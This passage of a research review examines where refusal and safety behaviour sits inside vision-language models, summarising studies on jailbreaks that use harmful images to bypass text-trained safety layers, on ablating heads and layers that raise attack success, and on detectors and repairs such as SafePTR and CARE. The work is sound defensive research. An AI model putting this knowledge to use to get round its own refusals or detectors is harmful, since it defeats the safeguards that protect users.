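Jiang and colleagues also used the weight-scaling test from the work on safety layers. When they increased the weights of these layers by 10%, refusals of harmless but alarming requests rose from 33 to 47. A 20% increase raised them to 49. Every request came with the same harmless picture and an instruction that the model did not need to describe it. The test therefore shows that these layers affect the refusal of alarming text when a picture is present, but not whether they affect the refusal of harmful pictures.

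### Images that miss the safety layers

The idea that images fail to trigger a safety mechanism built for text is slightly older. In *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2025) first argued in October 2024 that particular layers activate this mechanism, and that the hidden states of images differ too much from those of equivalent text for these layers to detect the harm.

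The researchers took 20,531 images of things such as guns, blood and cigarettes and had another model caption each one, so the same content existed as image and text. They then asked three vision-language models (VLMs) to describe the toxic content. Qwen-VL-Chat avoided a toxic reply for 87% of the gun captions but 6% of the gun images. LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B did so for 52% and 2%. On captions, each VLM did about as well as the language model inside it, so training on images had not damaged its safety on text. Two weaknesses of the test affect both captions and images. Describing a cigarette is hardly dangerous, and another small model, LLaMA-2-7B, judged whether the replies were toxic.

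To locate the mechanism, Xu and colleagues also applied the output matrix to every layer. They looked for the first layer at which an apology word gained more than any other word compared with the layer before:

D_j = log (P_j / P_(j−1))

Here P_j is the probability of the word at layer j. If "sorry" went from 0.1% to 2% in one layer, D would be log 20, or about 3. If no other word gained as much, that layer would count as the point of activation. One weakness is that the prompt told the model to reply "Sorry but I cannot..." if the input was toxic. The model may have been following that instruction at some of the layers found this way.

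Two interventions strengthen the case. Xu and colleagues blocked attention to a caption's harmful words in five layers at a time, and refusals fell most when those layers covered the activation layers. For images, they added the caption's average hidden state to every image token's hidden state. The models then refused more of the images, again mostly when it was added at the activation layers.

The second experiment shows that these layers can produce a refusal while the model is processing an image. It is weaker evidence that they usually fail to do so because of poor alignment. Adding the caption's hidden states makes the image's representation more like that of text, but it also adds information from a harmful caption, and harmful captions cause refusals by themselves.

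Xu and colleagues then trained a model to bring the hidden states of images closer to those of their captions at every layer, with no safety training on images. It avoided toxic replies for 9% to 31% of the harmful images, depending on the category, while LLaVA-1.6 with the same language model never exceeded 2%. Their theory predicts this improvement. Part of the gain might come from a related text that the system looks up for each image, since 5,000 of the available texts are harmful, but the model still did better than LLaVA-1.5 when they removed this step.

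### Input tensors that make the same layers respond

In *Security Tensors*, Li and colleagues compared text and images layer by layer in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, using the angle method from their earlier work on safety layers. For each kind of input, they plotted one curve of average similarity for 100 pairs of harmless requests and another for 100 pairs containing one harmless and one harmful request.

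With text alone, the two curves separated at about layer 9, were furthest apart near layer 20 and then came closer. When the input combined an image and text and the harm was in the image, the curves did not separate noticeably between layers 9 and 20. Li and colleagues conclude that the text-safety layers are inactive for harmful images.

Flat curves could have at least two other causes. First, as in the text-only study, the angle can miss a small component related to harm, especially if any two photographs already differ a lot. Second, the gap between the curves may reflect a coming refusal more than the detection of harm. If so, requests that the model is about to answer would show no gap, even if it had detected the harm, and the model refused only 24.8% of harmful image requests in the main test.

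The security tensors are small trained additions to the input, and the model's own weights stay fixed. One version consists of extra vectors between the image and the words (300 of them for Llama, 100 for the other two models). The other version is a fixed pattern of values added to every image. Li and colleagues trained each on 1,000 examples:

- 400 harmful images with innocent-sounding questions, for which the target was a refusal. The images showed blood, guns, insulting gestures or pornography.
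- 400 harmless images with questions worded much like those in the harmful set, for which the target was the model's original answer.
- 200 ordinary image-text requests, also with the original answer as the target.

The similar wording was there to stop the tensors from learning to refuse certain phrases whatever the image. It only partly worked, as the last two columns show. These give the share of new harmless requests with the same style of wording that the model refused, in per cent:

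| Model | Harmful refused, no tensor | Harmful refused, image tensor | Harmful refused, text tensor | Harmless lookalikes refused, image tensor | Harmless lookalikes refused, text tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 24.8 | 84.2 | 81.9 | 35.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 19.0 | 64.5 | 65.6 | 14.5 | 16.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7.7 | 49.5 | 52.0 | 20.5 | 4.5 |

The text tensor caused hardly any false refusals on ordinary harmless requests (0.5% in Llama), but the 38% for lookalikes means wording still mattered a good deal. Without the contrasting examples, false refusals of lookalikes exceeded 90% in Llama, and the tensors worked less well on kinds of harm missing from the training data.

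The results on those unseen kinds of harm are the best evidence in the study that the tensors draw on something the model already had. After training on four types of image, Llama with the text tensor refused 92.7% of harmful requests involving privacy and 78.9% of political ones. Training on 400 pictures of guns, blood and the like seems unlikely to create a new detector for privacy violations, but a language model whose safety training already covers privacy would need only a way to apply it.

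Li and colleagues also checked whether the text-safety layers now responded to images. They compared the hidden states of each request with and without the tensor. The tensor changed the hidden states of harmful requests more than those of harmless ones. This difference was negligible in early layers and grew over roughly layers 9 to 20, the same range as for text.

They call this strong evidence that the tensors activate the text mechanism. The match is suggestive, but some of it follows from the training. The tensors were trained to change the output on harmful images and not on harmless ones, so a difference had to appear somewhere before the last layer. Only its location is informative, and this model may make many kinds of decisions in its middle layers. A useful control would be a tensor trained to make the model answer in French whenever the image shows a boat. If the difference again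 grew between layers 9 and 20, the match would have little to do with safety.

### When unfamiliar inputs look harmful

In all these recordings, as in the early text-only work, the harmful and harmless inputs may differ in style or topic as well as in harm. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (Hua, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how serious this problem is.

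Researchers took hidden states from layer 16 of LLaVA and measured how far each new input was from a set of harmless examples. This simple detector was built without any examples of attacks, and it reached an AUROC of 0.994 on an existing test. The same method reached 0.977 with features from FLAVA, a general encoder of images and text that is unrelated to LLaVA's safety training. A detector can therefore get an almost perfect score on such a test by measuring how unusual an input is.

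Unusual but harmless inputs can cause false alarms. JailDAM, an earlier detector that learns only from harmless examples, had a precision of 0.949 in its original setting. When Hua and colleagues added unfamiliar harmless data, such as questions about medical images, precision fell to 0.569, so more than four in ten of its alarms were false.

Their remedy is to measure the distance to known harmful examples as well. A small trained network first compresses the last token's hidden state to 256 numbers. In Mahalanobis contrastive detection (MCD), each training dataset is a cloud of points with its own centre and spread, and the score is

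s = distance to the nearest harmless cloud − distance to the nearest harmful cloud

Mahalanobis distance accounts for a cloud's shape, so a given gap counts for less in directions where the cloud is wide. K-nearest contrastive detection (KCD) uses the distances to the 50th-nearest harmless example and the 50th-nearest harmful example instead of clouds. Suppose a question about an X-ray is 9 units from the nearest harmless cloud and 14 from the nearest harmful one. A detector that uses only harmless data might flag it because of the distance of 9. The contrastive score is 9 − 14 = −5, which means harmless. A jailbreak 9 units from the harmless cloud and 4 from the harmful one would score +5.

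Hua and colleagues chose the layers by comparing pairs of prompts that differ mainly in intent, such as one about sniping deals on a shopping site and one about sniping a person there. Harmful and harmless prompts were furthest apart at layers 14 to 16 in LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B and 20 to 22 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On a harder test that mixed text and images and included an unseen type of attack, MCD reached an AUROC of 0.986 in LLaVA and 0.981 in Qwen. But at the threshold they used, it flagged 15% of harmless inputs in LLaVA and 24% in Qwen.

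The detectors also failed on conversations that become harmful over several turns until the researchers added five to ten examples of such conversations to the training data. This suggests that the detectors did not learn to recognize harm in general from these layers, though the layers may contain the information needed to do so.

In the same study, Hua and colleagues measured an AUROC for HiddenDetect of 0.577 on harmful text rendered as images and 0.827 on MM-SafetyBench, compared with 0.846 and 0.997 in the original paper. The two studies didn't use identical harmless examples, so this is not an exact replication, but the size of the drop suggests that such results depend heavily on the choice of test data.

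### One mechanism reached late, or two

The layers these studies point to differ, partly because they measured different things:

| Model | What the researchers measured | Layers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B | Harmful and harmless prompts furthest apart | 14–16 | Hua and colleagues |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B | Refusal words stand out | 16–29 | Jiang and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Harmful and harmless prompts furthest apart | 20–22 | Hua and colleagues |
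| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Refusal words stand out | 22–26 | Hua and colleagues, using HiddenDetect |

In both models, the difference between harmful and harmless prompts peaks just before refusal words become prominent. This fits the account by Zhou, Yu and colleagues, in which a model detects harm first and produces refusal words later. A delay in refusal words therefore doesn't necessarily mean a delay in detecting harm. The output matrix is designed for the last layer and may decode earlier layers poorly, so a model could detect a harmful image at the usual depth even if no refusal word scores highly until much later.

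Even if the delay is real, it is poor evidence for a second mechanism. An image that takes longer to interpret would reach a shared mechanism late and produce the weak, late signal that Jiang and colleagues recorded. Xu and colleagues found that making image representations more like text increased refusals, which makes sense if the mechanism for text was already available to images. It is not obvious why a mechanism dedicated to images would work better when their representations resemble text.

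These recordings make it unlikely that a complete visual safety mechanism, from detection to refusal, operates in separate layers. They can't rule out a separate visual detector that passes its result to the shared layers, because the signal would be readable as refusal words only after it reached those layers.

A signal that a probe can read need not cause a refusal, and *Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes this point about VLMs. In HiddenDetect, for example, harmful and harmless requests were furthest apart at layers 22 to 24, but by the last layer many harmful ones had a lower refusal score than harmless ones. The earlier signal had largely lost its influence by the time the model chose its first word.

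Conversely, a model can decline to answer although it has the information it needs. *When Safety Overrides Vision* compared replies to ordinary questions about photographs with and without an instruction to abstain when unsure. To see whether the image still mattered when a model abstained, the researchers corrupted the image and measured the change in the score of the reply's first word. The image mattered at every depth. But the first word of an abstention might be "Not" or "Sorry", so this shows that the image influenced the abstention but not that the model had the answer. Suppressing the refusal-related activations brought back answers based on the image, which is more convincing evidence that the model had the answer.

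In their safety-neuron study, Li and colleagues also disabled the neurons they had identified. Disabling those identified using text reduced refusals in every image condition, while disabling those identified using images had no systematic effect.

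## Disabling parts of the language model at different depths

Researchers can test whether a model needs a particular layer to refuse by interfering with that layer and counting how many harmful requests the model then answers. Three studies of VLMs did this in 2025 and 2026. All three found that some layers matter more than others, but the layers they identified range from about a fifth of the way through the language model to just over halfway.

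### Five attention heads

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation*, argue that VLMs judge whether a request is safe before they have properly understood it. They divide the language model into three groups of layers:

- safety layers, where a little damage makes the model answer many more harmful requests
- fused layers, where the hidden states capture the meaning of the whole input and separate harmful from harmless
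- alignment layers, where the hidden states are close to readable language

To find the safety layers, the researchers examined attention heads, the units in each layer that determine which earlier tokens a token takes information from. They disabled one head at a time, recorded the final layer's activations over a set of inputs, and measured the angle by which the main direction of those activations had changed. A large angle means the head matters for that kind of input. They did this with 100 harmful requests that the model had refused and 100 ordinary questions about photographs, and excluded any head that ranked highly for both.

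The ten highest-scoring heads were mostly in the earlier layers. Disabling the top five raised the ASR by 59 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5-7B, 67 in MiniGPT-v2-7B and 47 on average. Wang and colleagues write these figures as percentages, but the test used only requests that the model had refused at first, so the ASR started at zero and a percentage increase would be meaningless. If the average covers all three models in the study, the ASR of the third, Qwen-VL-7B, rose by only about 15 points.

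Even 59 points is a lot for five heads, but some of it may have little to do with safety. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of a list of refusal phrases, so nonsense from a damaged model would also count. They don't compare the result with disabling five random heads. Their ranking may also favour early heads, because damage near the start can spread through more layers. These models also hardly ever refuse, so the safety heads explain a defence that almost never works. In the main test, MiniGPT-v2 answered 98.9% of the harmful requests in MM-SafetyBench.

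For the fused layers, the researchers plotted the last token's hidden states on a two-dimensional map that keeps similar points close together. In MiniGPT-v2, harmful and harmless inputs were mixed in the early layers, formed separate clusters around layer 15, and mixed again towards the end. The two groups came from different benchmarks, so differences in style could account for some of the clustering. For the alignment layers, the researchers converted each layer's hidden state into its five most likely tokens and measured the share that were readable words. This share rose steadily after layer 15 in LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2, and after layer 18 in Qwen-VL.

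### Feeding the middle layers back into earlier ones

Their defence takes what the model has worked out by the fused layer and inserts it at the nearest safety layer before it. That means from layer 15 to 13 in LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2, and from 18 to 17 in Qwen-VL. If H_s is a token's hidden state at the safety layer and H_f its hidden state at the fused layer, the new state at the safety layer is

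H_s′ = (H_s · H_f) / (H_f · H_f) × H_f

This keeps only the part of H_s that points in the same direction as H_f. For example, if H_s = (4, 2) and H_f = (1, 1), the fraction is 6/2 = 3 and the new state is (3, 3). Layer 14 then receives a state that points in the same direction as layer 15's output, so in effect the network processes an already interpreted input a second time.

A separate probe, trained on about 330 examples, makes the final decision. It uses the model's scores for the first word of the reply to reject requests that look harmful. With this defence, the attack success rate in LLaVA-1.5 fell from 97.9% to 0.6% on MM-SafetyBench and from 93.4% to 5.3% on VLGuard, where the harm can be in the image or the text. On FigStep, which renders harmful instructions as images, it fell from 95.2% to zero. Accuracy on ordinary visual questions barely changed.

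Most of that improvement comes from the probe. Without any feedback between layers, it still recognised at least 97% of harmful requests in MM-SafetyBench for all three models. The feedback made more difference on harder data. These are the shares of inputs that the probe labelled correctly, in per cent:

| Model | Harmful (VLGuard), probe alone | Harmful (VLGuard), with feedback | Harmless (MM-Vet), probe alone | Harmless (MM-Vet), with feedback |
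|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.2 | 94.4 | 87.5 | 96.0 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 86.8 | 89.4 | 69.7 | 87.0 |
| Qwen-VL | 82.1 | 90.6 | 78.0 | 94.7 |

The feedback evidently makes harm easier to detect from the output. The explanation that early safety layers lacked the understanding found in the middle layers is less well supported. In Qwen-VL, overall accuracy was 98.5% with feedback from layer 18 to 17, and still 96.5% with feedback from layer 7 to 6. According to Wang and colleagues, layer 7 comes well before the model has understood the input, so feedback from it should have helped little.

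They also gave MiniGPT-v2 some safety training and repeated the search. The fused layer moved from 15 to 12, and the safety layer they chose for the feedback moved from 13 to 6. The architecture was the same, so these positions depend at least partly on training.

### Hiding the harmful input for two layers

In *SafePTR*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2025) reversed the experiment by leaving the model's defences alone and removing the harmful input, whether image or text, from two or four consecutive layers at a time. The layers that mattered were 7 and 8 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, and 4 and 5 in DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny. Removing the harmful input there cut the ASR from 67.3% to 4.2%, while removing it in later layers helped much less.

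This does not show that layers 7 and 8 contain a safety mechanism, because they may instead be where the rest of the network picks up the content of the image. If so, hiding the image at those layers keeps the user's request from reaching the rest of the network, so the model can't give a harmful answer to it. Hiding the image after layer 8 would be too late, because its content would already have been passed on. Confusingly, Chen and colleagues call the layers *after* this window "safety layers", although their intervention did little there.

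They then looked for the tokens responsible by measuring how far each token's hidden state was from that of an instruction to answer safely. They marked tokens beyond a threshold as harmful. These made up only 0.6% of tokens in LLaVA-1.5 and between 0.8% and 1.7% in the other two models. Some covered armed figures and smoke, and others covered parts of the background.

The defence, called prune-then-restore, has three steps:

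1. It adds the safety instruction to the input and, at the vulnerable layers, ranks image tokens and text tokens separately by their distance from it.
2. It removes the most distant 10% of each for those two layers.
3. A parallel copy of the computation processes the full input as normal, and the removed tokens return from that copy once the two layers are over.

Average ASR in per cent, before and after:

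| Model | JailbreakV-28K (mainly text attacks) | MM-SafetyBench (images) | FigStep (rendered text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.7 → 0.9 | 52.3 → 1.2 | 51.0 → 1.6 |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 58.3 → 6.4 | 44.7 → 8.0 | 53.4 → 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 72.7 → 2.4 | 59.4 → 3.5 | 54.4 → 0.4 |

In the third step, LLaVA-1.5 gets every token back from layer 9 onwards, including those the method marked as harmful, yet the attacks still fail. On FigStep, the attack success rate was 3.8% when the tokens stayed out and 1.6% when they returned. The attacks must therefore depend largely on what happens in layers 7 and 8.

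The evidence is weaker for the claim that under 1% of tokens cause the harm. If the claim were true and the ranking found those tokens, removing the top 2.5% should be more than enough to prevent it. But removing 2.5% only reduced the attack success rate on FigStep from 51.0% to 39.4%, whereas removing 5% reduced it to 4.2%. Either the ranking misses many of the harmful tokens or the harm is spread over more than 1% of tokens.

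Chen and colleagues identified the vulnerable layers using attacks that put the harmful content in images, and a defence applied at those layers also worked against attacks that put it mainly in the text. This is some evidence that text and images influence the model at a similar depth, but it isn't conclusive because the defence always removes both text and image tokens.

### Blocking the middle layers, then repairing them

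In *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models*, Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026) used what they call causal mediation analysis, in which they changed one component and observed how the output responded. They first blocked layers, and the attack success rate (ASR) rose most when they blocked layers 12 to 14 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and layers 16 to 18 in LLaVA-OneVision-8B. If blocking a layer makes attacks succeed more often, the layer must have been helping to prevent them, yet the paper describes these layers as containing pathways for unsafe behaviour.

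They also compared the hidden states of 500 jailbreak attempts and 500 ordinary questions. In LLaVA-OneVision, the two groups were furthest apart at layer 17, in the middle of the band of layers they had found by blocking. In Qwen2.5-VL, the groups were furthest apart at layers 12 and 13, according to the supplement to *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models*. The plot in the supplement covers only layers 7 to 20, so it could not have shown a peak after layer 20.

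In the critical layers of both models, Fu and colleagues separately flattened the attention and disabled the feed-forward network, the part that transforms each token's vector after attention. Disabling the feed-forward networks raised the ASR much more. This does not necessarily conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that certain attention heads matter for safety, because they examined only attention heads, and most of the heads they linked to safety were in earlier layers.

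The supplement shows that the ASR for Qwen2.5-VL stayed at or below 65% in every version of this test, so at least 35% of the harmful requests still failed to get a harmful answer with the critical layers blocked. Some of those failures could be poor answers rather than refusals, but other layers may well contribute to refusal, or self-repair may have hidden part of the effect of the blocking.

Their defence, CARE, corrects the feed-forward outputs in the critical layers. It looks for directions u in which activations vary a lot for harmful inputs and little for harmless ones, by solving

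C_m u = λ C_b u

where C_m and C_b are the covariance matrices of the activations for harmful and harmless inputs. If activations vary four times as much along u for harmful inputs, λ is 4. CARE removes the 256 directions with the highest λ and puts back some of the harmless pattern in their place. It calculates one correction from image tokens and another from text tokens, then blends them.

In Qwen2.5-VL, the attack success rate fell from 20.0% to 6.6% on JailBreakV and from 36.3% to 8.7% on MM-SafetyBench. Removing random directions as a control had no such effect. The lower attack success rate came with some extra over-refusal, as the share of questions refused in a harmless but alarming set rose from 15.1% to 21.9%.

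Fu and colleagues then applied the correction at different depths to see where it worked best. The figures are the mean ASR in per cent, with the layers in brackets:

| Model | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 26.8 (1–12) | 21.7 (16–24) | 23.8 (25–35) |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 12.1 (1–9) | 11.5 (10–18) | 13.8 (19–26) |

The middle layers have the best results in both models, but only narrowly. In Qwen2.5-VL, they beat the early layers by 0.6 percentage points. Fu and colleagues give no margin of error and don't say how many requests each figure is based on. If each figure were based on 1,000 independent requests, its margin of error from chance alone would be about two points either way. The largest difference in the table, 5.1 points in LLaVA-OneVision, is more likely to be real.

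In Qwen2.5-VL, the correction works notably well even in the wrong place. Correcting the early layers lowered the ASR from 20% or 36%, depending on the benchmark, to 12.1%. The best ranges for correction are nine layers wide and the blocked bands only three, so the match between them isn't very precise, although Fu and colleagues say that the best layers for correction coincide precisely with those they had found by blocking.

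### Where the studies place the critical layers

The percentages below are the layer number divided by the number of layers in the language model, which allows a fairer comparison between models of different sizes. The figure of 36 layers for LLaVA-OneVision is inferred from the highest layer that Fu and colleagues corrected, layer 35. Some studies count layers from 0 and others from 1, so any position could be off by one layer.

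| Model | What happens there | Layers | Depth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat (text only) | Larger weights increase refusals most | 6–14 of 32 | 19–44% | *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, MiniGPT-4-7B | Hiding harmful input stops attacks | 7–8 of 32 | 22–25% | Chen and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | Hiding harmful input stops attacks | 4–5 of 12 | 33–42% | Chen and colleagues |
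| LLaVA-1.5-7B, MiniGPT-v2-7B | Safety layer chosen for feedback | 13 of 32 | 41% | Wang and colleagues |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, MiniGPT-v2-7B | Fused layer | 15 of 32 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen-VL-7B | Safety layer chosen for feedback | 17 of 32 | 53% | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen-VL-7B | Fused layer | 18 of 32 | 56% | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Blocking raises ASR most | 12–14 of 28 | 43–50% | Fu and colleagues |
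| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | Blocking raises ASR most | 16–18 of 36 | 44–50% | Fu and colleagues |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B | Harmful and harmless prompts furthest apart | 14–16 of 32 | 44–50% | Hua and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Harmful and harmless prompts furthest apart | 20–22 of 28 | 71–79% | Hua and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Correction works best | 10–18 of 28 | 36–64% | Fu and colleagues |
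| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | Correction works best | 16–24 of 36 | 44–67% | Fu and colleagues |

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things, as the second column shows. Chen and colleagues found where harmful input gains its influence over the rest of the network. Hua and colleagues found where harmful and harmless inputs are easiest to tell apart. Fu and colleagues found which layers the model needs to resist an attack, and then where an outside correction works best. There is no reason for these to be the same layer. In LLaVA-1.5, they come in a sensible order, with harmful input taking effect at layers 7 and 8 and the clearest separation by meaning near layer 15.

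Wang and colleagues chose layers 13 and 17 as their safety layers because these were closest to the fused layer, and hidden states from distant layers don't combine well. They found the most important heads elsewhere, mostly further forward, which would bring their result closer to that of Chen and colleagues.

Some of the disagreement remains. Both studies measured how far apart harmful and harmless inputs are in Qwen2.5-VL, but Fu and colleagues found the greatest separation at layers 12 and 13, while Hua and colleagues found it at layers 20 to 22. Hua and colleagues used pairs of prompts that differ mainly in intent, whereas Fu and colleagues compared jailbreaks with ordinary visual questions, which differ in many other ways. Those other differences could partly explain the earlier peak, and the limited range of the plot makes the results harder to compare.

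### Uneven depth is not separate defence

These experiments are good evidence that depth matters. Hiding the same input at layers 7 and 8 has a very different effect from hiding it later, and blocking three middle layers does more damage than blocking others. There is less evidence for the stronger claim that a narrow band of layers is responsible for most of the model's safety behavior. The bands vary with the model, the method and the training, and in Qwen2.5-VL a correction works almost as well outside the band as in it.

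None of the three studies reports a double dissociation between two bands of layers, so none shows that two depths defend independently. Wang and colleagues come closest to describing two depths with different roles, but they disabled only the heads, not the fused layers. In their account, one depth makes the decision and the other processes the request's meaning too late to affect it, so neither serves as a backup for the other. Fu and colleagues tested text-only and image versions of the same requests, but they blocked the same layers for both, so they could not have found a second band that protects only one kind of input.

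CARE's two corrections provide the result most like a double dissociation. In Qwen2.5-VL, leaving out the text correction raised the ASR on JailBreakV by 7.8 points, and leaving out the image correction raised it by 4.2. For images with small computed alterations, leaving out the image correction had the larger effect, raising the ASR by 41.5 points, compared with 10.9 for the text correction. Harmful text and harmful images therefore seem to affect the hidden states in partly different ways. But each correction helped against both kinds of attack, and both corrections act on the same layers.

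## Whether the image encoder has a defence of its own

The experiments on depth changed the language model, which processes both text and images. The image encoder is a better place to look for a separate defence because typed words never pass through it. Any such defence would have to work through the features the encoder passes on. Two studies altered the encoder's output while a VLM was running and counted refusals or harmful replies. Both found large effects, but these can also occur because the language model no longer receives a usable image.

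### Features from an unfamiliar layer

A VLM's language model normally receives image features from a fixed layer near the end of the image encoder, such as the second-to-last layer in LLaVA-1.5. In *Layer-wise Alignment*, Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2025) used features from other encoder layers without changing the rest of the model. The projector can accept these features because every encoder layer outputs vectors of the same size.

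Each test request combined harmful text with a harmless image, such as a city skyline. Llama Guard, a separate classifier, judged whether the reply was harmful. The table shows LLaVA-1.5's average attack success rate (ASR), in per cent, before and after the safety training that Bachu and colleagues propose. The last column shows accuracy on ordinary questions about images.

| Encoder layers used | Custom prompts | Red-team queries | AdvBench requests with photographs | Visual questions answered correctly |
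|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 75.4 → 45.2 | 53.8 → 18.4 | 83.3 → 67.9 | 24.8 → 24.9 |
| 9–16 | 70.0 → 47.5 | 49.3 → 9.6 | 53.5 → 37.8 | 47.3 → 46.5 |
| 17–24 | 48.5 → 21.3 | 48.6 → 3.5 | 51.2 → 21.6 | 74.1 → 73.3 |

Before the training, the choice of encoder layer made a big difference on two of the test sets but little difference on the red-team queries, where the figures for all three groups of layers were between 48% and 54%.

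The absolute rates are doubtful. *Unfair Alignment* (Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reported 50.0%, 46.6% and 21.4% for the same groups of layers, on custom prompts built the same way. The published rates are 23 to 27 percentage points higher, but the average toxicity scores in the two versions differ by at most 0.01. The replies were therefore probably the same, and the rates probably differ because Llama Guard was set up differently to judge them.

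According to the appendix to *Layer-wise Alignment*, Llama Guard also made mistakes, once labelling a single Cyrillic letter unsafe, and features from early layers sometimes led to incoherent replies. However, three volunteers rated 200 replies without knowing which settings had produced them, and their ratings confirmed that the training reduced harmful answers.

### Why a harmless image can weaken refusal

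Bachu and colleagues attribute the effect to a mismatch with training. The language model learned to work with features from one encoder layer. Features from another layer, combined with the text of the request, put it in a state unlike any in its safety training, so it may fail to refuse.

They also describe their finding as an uneven distribution of harmful information across the encoder's layers, and in the 2024 version they called it an unfair distribution of safety. Both phrases suggest that some encoder layers have a defence and others lack one. The experiment can't show this because the harm was in the text, which the encoder never receives, and a visual safety mechanism would have had nothing to detect in a picture of a skyline.

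The accuracy figures fit the mismatch explanation much better. LLaVA-1.5 answered only a quarter of the visual questions correctly with features from the first eight layers, and three-quarters with features from the last eight. The language model was evidently receiving features it could barely use. An uninformative picture alone doesn't have this effect, since blank and noisy images barely raised the ASR in MMJailBench.

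Llama 3.2 was much less affected. In the 2024 version, its ASR averaged 13.7% with features from early encoder layers, 0.4% from middle layers and 1.3% from late ones, although one early layer reached 58%. Bachu and colleagues suggest that this is because Llama 3.2 had safety training with images, whereas in LLaVA-1.5 only the language model had safety training. This explanation is reasonable, but the two models also have different encoders and language models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety training.

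A more direct test would be to retrain only the projector, using ordinary captions, so that the language model could interpret features from an early encoder layer. If refusals returned even though the training data contained no safety examples, the mismatch would be the likely cause.

### Safety training for one encoder layer at a time

The remedy that Bachu and colleagues propose is a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to give replies that people prefer. They first train a reward model, a small network that scores replies, on 160,000 human comparisons. Training for a chosen encoder layer then proceeds as follows:

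1. The VLM answers a harmful request accompanied by a harmless image, using features from that layer.
2. The reward model scores the reply.
3. The algorithm subtracts a penalty if the language model has moved too far from its original behaviour.
4. It adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely, with a limit on the size of each adjustment.

The quantity it tries to increase is

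R = r(x, y) − β × D(new, original)

Here r is the reward model's score for reply y to request x, D is the divergence between the new and original language models, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A reply with a score of 0.9 and a penalty of 0.2 would count as 0.7. The method, layer-wise PPO, differs from standard PPO only in which encoder layer supplies the image features.

Averaged over the three groups of layers, the attack success rate fell from 64.6% to 38.0% on the custom prompts, from 50.6% to 10.5% on the red-team queries and from 62.7% to 42.4% on AdvBench. Accuracy on visual questions hardly changed.

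Training adjusted only small additions to the language model and left the encoder and projector frozen, so all of the improvement came from the language model. Accuracy with features from the first eight layers stayed at about 25%, so the language model became more likely to refuse harmful text without getting better at interpreting the image. This is good evidence that a weakness related to the encoder can be fixed without changing the encoder, and that such a fix doesn't give the encoder a defence of its own.

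Some of the improvement may reflect confusion more than recognition of harm. In two of the published examples, the trained model replied that it was not sure what the user was asking instead of clearly refusing, which also lowers the attack success rate. The remedy also covers only one encoder layer at a time, and *Layer-wise Alignment* leaves training for all layers at once to future work.

Bachu and colleagues warn that models combining features from several encoder layers could be more exposed to this problem. Qwen3-VL is such a model, but the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* says that it was trained with those features and that the encoder was trained too. The features are therefore less unfamiliar to it than to LLaVA-1.5, and the encoder could have learned something that affects refusal.

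### Where safe and unsafe images differ

Karamat, Hassan and Chamon examined the encoder of Qwen3-VL-4B in *Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models*. Their unsafe inputs came from UnsafeBench, a collection of harmful and harmless images, so this time the encoder did process the harmful content.

They first compared 100 safe and 100 unsafe inputs at each layer. They combined the hidden states for each input into a single vector and measured the angles between pairs of these vectors. Two differences summarise the result:

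d₁ = average angle between safe and unsafe inputs − average angle between two safe inputs

d₂ = average angle between safe and unsafe inputs − average angle between two unsafe inputs

Suppose the three averages were 40°, 36° and 42°, in that order. Then d₁ would be 4° and d₂ would be −2°. Unsafe inputs would be further from safe inputs than safe inputs are from each other, but unsafe inputs would be even further from each other.

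Karamat and colleagues found roughly this early in the encoder of a second model, InternVL2.5-4B, where d₂ started negative and became positive in deeper layers. They describe a similar change in Qwen3-VL-4B. This is not surprising, since a weapon and a wound may have little in common visually, but it suggests that the early encoder layers don't group unsafe images together simply because they are unsafe.

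In both VLMs, the differences were largest in the language model's early layers. Most of the studies of depth in the language model placed the important layers deeper, but they mainly used the last token's hidden state or intervened directly.

Karamat and colleagues selected two regions of Qwen3-VL-4B's encoder, layers 7 to 10 and layers 18 to 22, for further experiments. They measured only divergence in InternVL2.5-4B, so all the evidence on how refusals are affected comes from one model.

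At layer 20, subtracting the average safe hidden state from the average unsafe one gave a direction that separated safe and unsafe images well. This is weak evidence of a safety mechanism for two reasons. First, an encoder that can recognise objects such as guns will separate many unsafe images from safe ones without any safety training. Hua and colleagues achieved a similar separation with FLAVA, a general encoder. Second, a direction fitted to 200 examples in about a thousand dimensions can separate even randomly chosen groups if researchers test it on the same examples. Karamat and colleagues list evaluation on held-out data as future work.

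### Making the encoder's output larger or smaller

The next experiment multiplied the hidden states in a region by a constant:

h′ = αh

With α = 0.85, every number in the vector shrinks by 15%. Repeating this at four layers in a row can leave as little as 52% of the original signal (0.85⁴).

The table shows refusal rates in per cent. The safe images in UnsafeBench are difficult cases that resemble unsafe images, while the captioned images are ordinary pictures from Google Conceptual Captions.

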